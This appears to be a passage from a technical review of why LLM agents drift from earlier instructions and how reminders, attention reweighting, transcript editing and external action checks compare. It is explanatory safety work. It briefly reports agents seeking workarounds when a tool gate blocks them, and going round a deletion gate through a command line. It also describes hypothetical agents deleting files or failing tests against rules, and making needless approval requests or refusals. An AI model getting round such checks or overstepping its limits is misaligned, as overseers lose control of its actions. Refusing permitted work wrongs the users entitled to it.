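A separate model restores the specific rule by extracting it when the user first states it, storing it with a note of when it applies, and later matching the stored rules against each new task.

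The general reminder to respect earlier constraints had a small effect, within the normal variation between runs. If Qwen had been taking the rule into account but giving it too little weight, the reminder should have helped more. It seems that the model usually hadn't connected the old rule with the new request, and that supplying the rule's text made that connection.

In Kruthof's experiment, by contrast, rereading the brief hardly helped three models that could already recite it. A reminder may therefore work well when the model hasn't retrieved a rule and poorly when it has retrieved the rule but follows another demand. If so, a failed reminder would be better evidence than a successful one, because it counts against both position and deletion as explanations for the lapse.

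Reminders can also cause overweighting, as Zhu and Yuan showed with a reminder that still contained a superseded rule. If a harness repeated Mara's ban on writing to Halden every ten steps but missed her later permission, it would create the problem it was meant to prevent. One way to avoid reminders at run time is to use them only in training. *OPRD* (2026) shows them to a teacher model that evaluates a coding agent's turns.

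### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that an agent's drift from its instructions settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. If drift instead grew with every turn, reminders could only postpone the failure.

They measure drift by comparing two models that read the same conversation. One is the model they are testing. The other is GPT-4.1, which also has the original goal and stands in for a model that keeps to it. If $q_t(y)$ and $p_t(y)$ are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 give to a next token *y* at turn *t*, the drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

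$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

This measure of drift is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. But two models can word a reply differently while both pursue the goal, so some of the measured drift may be only a difference in style.

Dongre and colleagues describe how drift changes from one turn to the next with a recurrence:

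$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. The stable level $D^*$ is the amount of drift at which the expected change is zero. The estimate, $D^* = -a/b$, comes from fitting a straight line, $a + bD_t$, to the changes between turns.

For Llama-3.1-8B without reminders, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.432, which gives a stable level of 20.4. If drift were 25 at one turn, the line would predict 18.4 at the next turn and 21.3 at the one after, and later predictions would gradually approach 20.4.

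These estimates come from an eight-turn writing task. The model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100 to 200 words, while the user asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B went over the word limit on the second and third turns and came back within it after a reminder on the fourth.

The other experiment used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The tested models played a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, while the service agent's replies stayed fixed. A reminder restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 rated each of the models' replies from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's profile and goal.

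| Model | Drift without reminders | Drift with reminders | Judge's score without | Judge's score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders lowered average drift by 6 to 12% and raised the judge's scores by 16 to 27%. Another table in the paper gives quite different values for the same kind of comparison, including drift of only 0.25 to 0.53 without reminders. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

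The claim that drift settles at a stable level is weaker. Dongre and colleagues treat the negative slope *b* as evidence of a force that pulls the model back toward its goal, but random drift around a constant average would also produce a negative slope. A high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. Three of the six slopes they report are within 0.05 of that. The data show that drift didn't grow steadily, but not that a force was pulling the model back.

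A negative slope doesn't guarantee stability either. In the recurrence, a deviation from the stable level is multiplied by $1 + b$ at each turn, so it shrinks only if *b* is between −2 and 0. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, *b* was −2.44. Taken literally, this means deviations switch sign and grow by 44% every turn. The slope is probably this steep because eight turns give only seven changes to fit a line to.

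Reminders also didn't always lower the estimated level. It fell from 20.4 to 17.6 in Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 in Llama-3.1-70B, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The recurrence doesn't predict a lasting shift from two reminders, because the effect of each should wear off unless the reminder keeps working after its turn. Drift did resume in some of the τ-bench runs.

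The absence of growth counts slightly against attention dilution, which predicts a steady decline. But conversations of about ten turns are too short to show what would happen after 200 steps, and Mistral's use of bullet points in Gamage's experiment was still getting worse at turn 25.

### Raising attention to the rule

Reminders add text to the conversation. For a more direct test of dilution, Li and colleagues left the text unchanged and changed how strongly the model attended to the system prompt. Their method, split-softmax, works during generation and needs no retraining.

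At each step, the software adds up the attention weights on the system prompt's tokens in one head. Call this share π. It then rescales every weight $w_j$:

$$w'_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,w_j & \text{if token } j \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,w_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The exponent *k* lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller *k* means a stronger intervention. If the system prompt receives 4% of a head's attention and *k* is 0.5, its new share is the square root of 0.04, which is 0.2, or 20%. The software multiplies the system prompt's weights by 5 and all others by 0.8/0.96, or about 0.83, so the weights still sum to one.

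If the original share later falls fourfold to 1%, the adjusted share falls only twofold, to 10%. The method therefore slows dilution but does not stop it.

Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations, using 20 pairings of system prompts. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and stronger settings lowered it more. To compare them fairly, the team used settings that caused about the same loss on MMLU.

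At matched losses, split-softmax on average kept the chatbot at least as close to its system prompt as the other methods. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in later ones. Split-softmax did better than repetition near the beginning of a conversation but worse near the end.

Split-softmax's success supports the position account, because the method increases attention to the system prompt without changing the instruction's wording, place or number of copies. However, extra attention could also help a rule overcome a competing request or a bad habit. Repetition worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation, when the system prompt's share of attention should have been lowest, and dilution alone does not easily explain this. A recent copy may offer something that more attention to a distant one doesn't. But split-softmax with a fixed *k* also leaves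 the prompt with less attention as its original share falls, which could explain the same result.

The loss on MMLU isn't surprising, because the method changes every head, including those unrelated to instructions. It also keeps the relative attention among system prompt tokens the same, so if the first token is an attention sink and counts as part of the system prompt, much of the extra attention may be wasted on it.

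More selective changes can have larger effects, as when Guo, Fang and colleagues shifted attention from outdated values to the current one. But their software needed correct information about which value was current, and the office assistant may get that wrong about Halden. Split-softmax wouldn't help either, because both of Mara's messages are outside the system prompt.

Calibration would instead estimate how much attention each position receives regardless of its content, then remove the differences between positions. In principle, this tests the U-shaped curve more cleanly than split-softmax does, because it doesn't favour the rule. It wouldn't counteract dilution, which affects all positions alike. All these methods require access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a hosted model don't normally have.

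### Editing the transcript

If an agent copies its own past behaviour, removing the bad examples should help. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) gives a related reason to remove them, which he calls context poisoning. Once an error gets into the transcript, the model may be unable to get past it. In his example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing a Pokémon game in which a thirsty guard wants lemonade, but it spent many hours looking for tea, which the guard wants in a later remake.

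Editing might not have fixed this case. The idea of the tea probably came from Gemini's training data, so the model could have repeated the mistake after a fresh start. A note that this guard accepts lemonade would have been more useful.

The experiments described earlier support removing past text in some cases and adding a correction in others. Blanking out a model's past replies helped even when the transcript's length stayed the same, which is good evidence that the model had been imitating them, but it hurt performance in coding tasks that built on those replies. When an error was still in the agent's work, Pakhomov and colleagues got better results by adding a truthful note than by rewriting the history.

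Editing the transcript can also raise costs and disrupt the model's reasoning. Anthropic advises developers to keep the history of Claude Fable 5.1 append-only. If an earlier turn is changed, cached text from that point on can't be reused. The change also invalidates the model's saved reasoning from later turns, so the request may fail or the reasoning may disappear. Cached text costs $0.25 per million tokens, 2.5% of the model's normal input price. Reading a 160,000-token transcript from the cache costs 4 cents, while processing it afresh costs $1.60.

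A harness can often add a correction instead. Anthropic lets developers append a system message mid-conversation, which leaves the cached text intact and gives the new instruction more authority than ordinary user text. The architects' office could use one to say that the ban on Halden has ended. The original ban and the assistant's thirty notes about skipping letters would remain in the transcript, so this would test whether a recent, authoritative correction can outweigh them.

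A more drastic option is to start a new transcript from a record of the task. In an earlier guide, Anthropic suggested having a fresh session read a progress file, a file of test results and the project's version history. For the office assistant, the record might list the finished folders and include the new permission to write to Halden. If the assistant was copying its earlier refusals, it should answer the next letter, because the new transcript contains no refusals.

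A fresh start also removes most of the text that competes with the system prompt and brings the remaining instructions close to the current step, so the position account predicts an improvement too. An experimenter could separate the two accounts by adding unrelated text until the new transcript is as long as the old one. If the imitation account is right, the improvement should remain after the text is added. The record is another summary, so an agent that starts from it will lose any rule the record omits.

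### Limits outside the model

The office could also change the deletion tool so that it requires Mara's approval before removing anything. The assistant could not then delete the forty renderings on its own, whether it had forgotten the rule, copied a bad habit or decided that the full drive mattered more. Willison added this kind of check to a database agent, whose tool for writing data shows the user the proposed changes and requires approval before making them.

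The remedy of Shen and colleagues includes a program that compares each tool call with the stored rules before the call runs. If the agent is about to delete a file without the required backup, the program makes the backup and checks the deletion again. If it can't repair the problem, or if a rule prohibits the action altogether, it blocks the call.

With this check alone, Qwen3.5-4B completed 2.1% of tasks while breaking a rule, down from 31.1%, and completed 77.1% safely, up from 47.0%. Combining the check with restored rules changed these figures to 1.9% and 81.2%. In GPT-5.5, the combination eliminated violations and raised safe completions from 76.3% to 94.0%.

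The check did so well partly because the benchmark suits it. All the core scenarios require one specific step before another, and a program can verify this and often perform the required step itself. A rule such as "don't send anything that might embarrass a client" would be much harder to check. The system still depends on a model to extract each rule. With the combined remedy, Qwen's violation rate was 1.9% in all five runs, or two of the 103 scenarios each time. This consistency suggests that the system mishandled particular rules rather than failing at random.

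Shen and colleagues' argument for a hard check is that small risks accumulate. If the chance of a violation is at least ε at every opportunity, the chance of at least one in *n* opportunities is at least

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

GPT-5.5 still broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the user had just restated it. At that rate, an agent would have a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 similar opportunities. Over an endless run, the chance of a violation approaches certainty unless the risk at each opportunity shrinks fast enough. If that risk started at 50% and halved each time, the agent would have a 29% chance of never breaking the rule.

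In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that repeating safety rules in prompts isn't enough. They propose storing each rule as a signed record with a version, a scope, a priority and an expiry date, and checking every critical action against the current records. In their example, an agent fixing a login fault may edit only the relevant folder, and the check stops it from deleting a failing test. Their guarantee assumes that every critical action passes through the check and that the software translates each rule accurately.

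Both assumptions can fail. A gate on the deletion tool won't stop an agent that can delete files through a general command line, and some agents look for a workaround when blocked, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's tests.

Approval gates also take people's time. If Mara has to approve forty deletions one by one, she may stop reading the requests. If she is away, the work stops. OpenAI suggests requiring confirmation for destructive actions, purchases, changes to outside systems and major expansions of the task, while letting the agent make ordinary local changes without asking. The office could also show Mara all forty files in a single request.

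A versioned record would settle which of Mara's messages about Halden is in force, at least for the software. But a gate can only stop the assistant from writing when it shouldn't. It doesn't protect against overweighting, because it can't make the assistant write when it may.

Because a gate works regardless of the cause, its success doesn't favour any of the four accounts. Its log could still be useful evidence. If the office recorded every deletion the gate stopped, it could see, without losing any files, whether attempts became more common as the transcript grew, began after a compaction, followed earlier attempts or occurred whenever the drive was full.

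| Remedy | Account tested | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put instructions at the end of a long prompt | Position | Anthropic once reported gains of up to 30% for questions about documents | Weak for agents, whose transcripts keep growing |
| Repeat a rule in the system prompt | Position and priority | OpenAI reports unnecessary requests for approval | Weak; no separate measurement of repetition |
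| Restate the specific rule | Position, deletion and priority together | GPT-5.5's violations fell from 12.4% to 1.0% with nothing deleted | Strong that it works, moderate for position |
| Give a general reminder | Priority | Qwen3.5-4B's violations fell only from 31.1% to 28.0% | Moderate evidence against priority, from one small model |
| Remind a model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 | None singled out | Drift fell by 6 to 12% | Weak; short dialogues and inconsistent figures |
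| Raise attention with split-softmax | Position, in the form of dilution | Better obedience, with some loss of general knowledge | Moderate; one old model and short conversations |
| Replace the model's past replies | Imitation | Better answers even at the same length, but worse coding | Moderate; measures task success, not obedience |
| Start afresh from a task record | Imitation and position together | Anthropic recommends it for long coding projects | Weak as a test, because length and history change together |
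| Pin rules through compaction | Deletion | Violations fell to zero in all seven models | Strong |
| Check actions outside the model | None | Qwen3.5-4B's violations fell from 31.1% to 2.1% | Strong for rules that a program can check |
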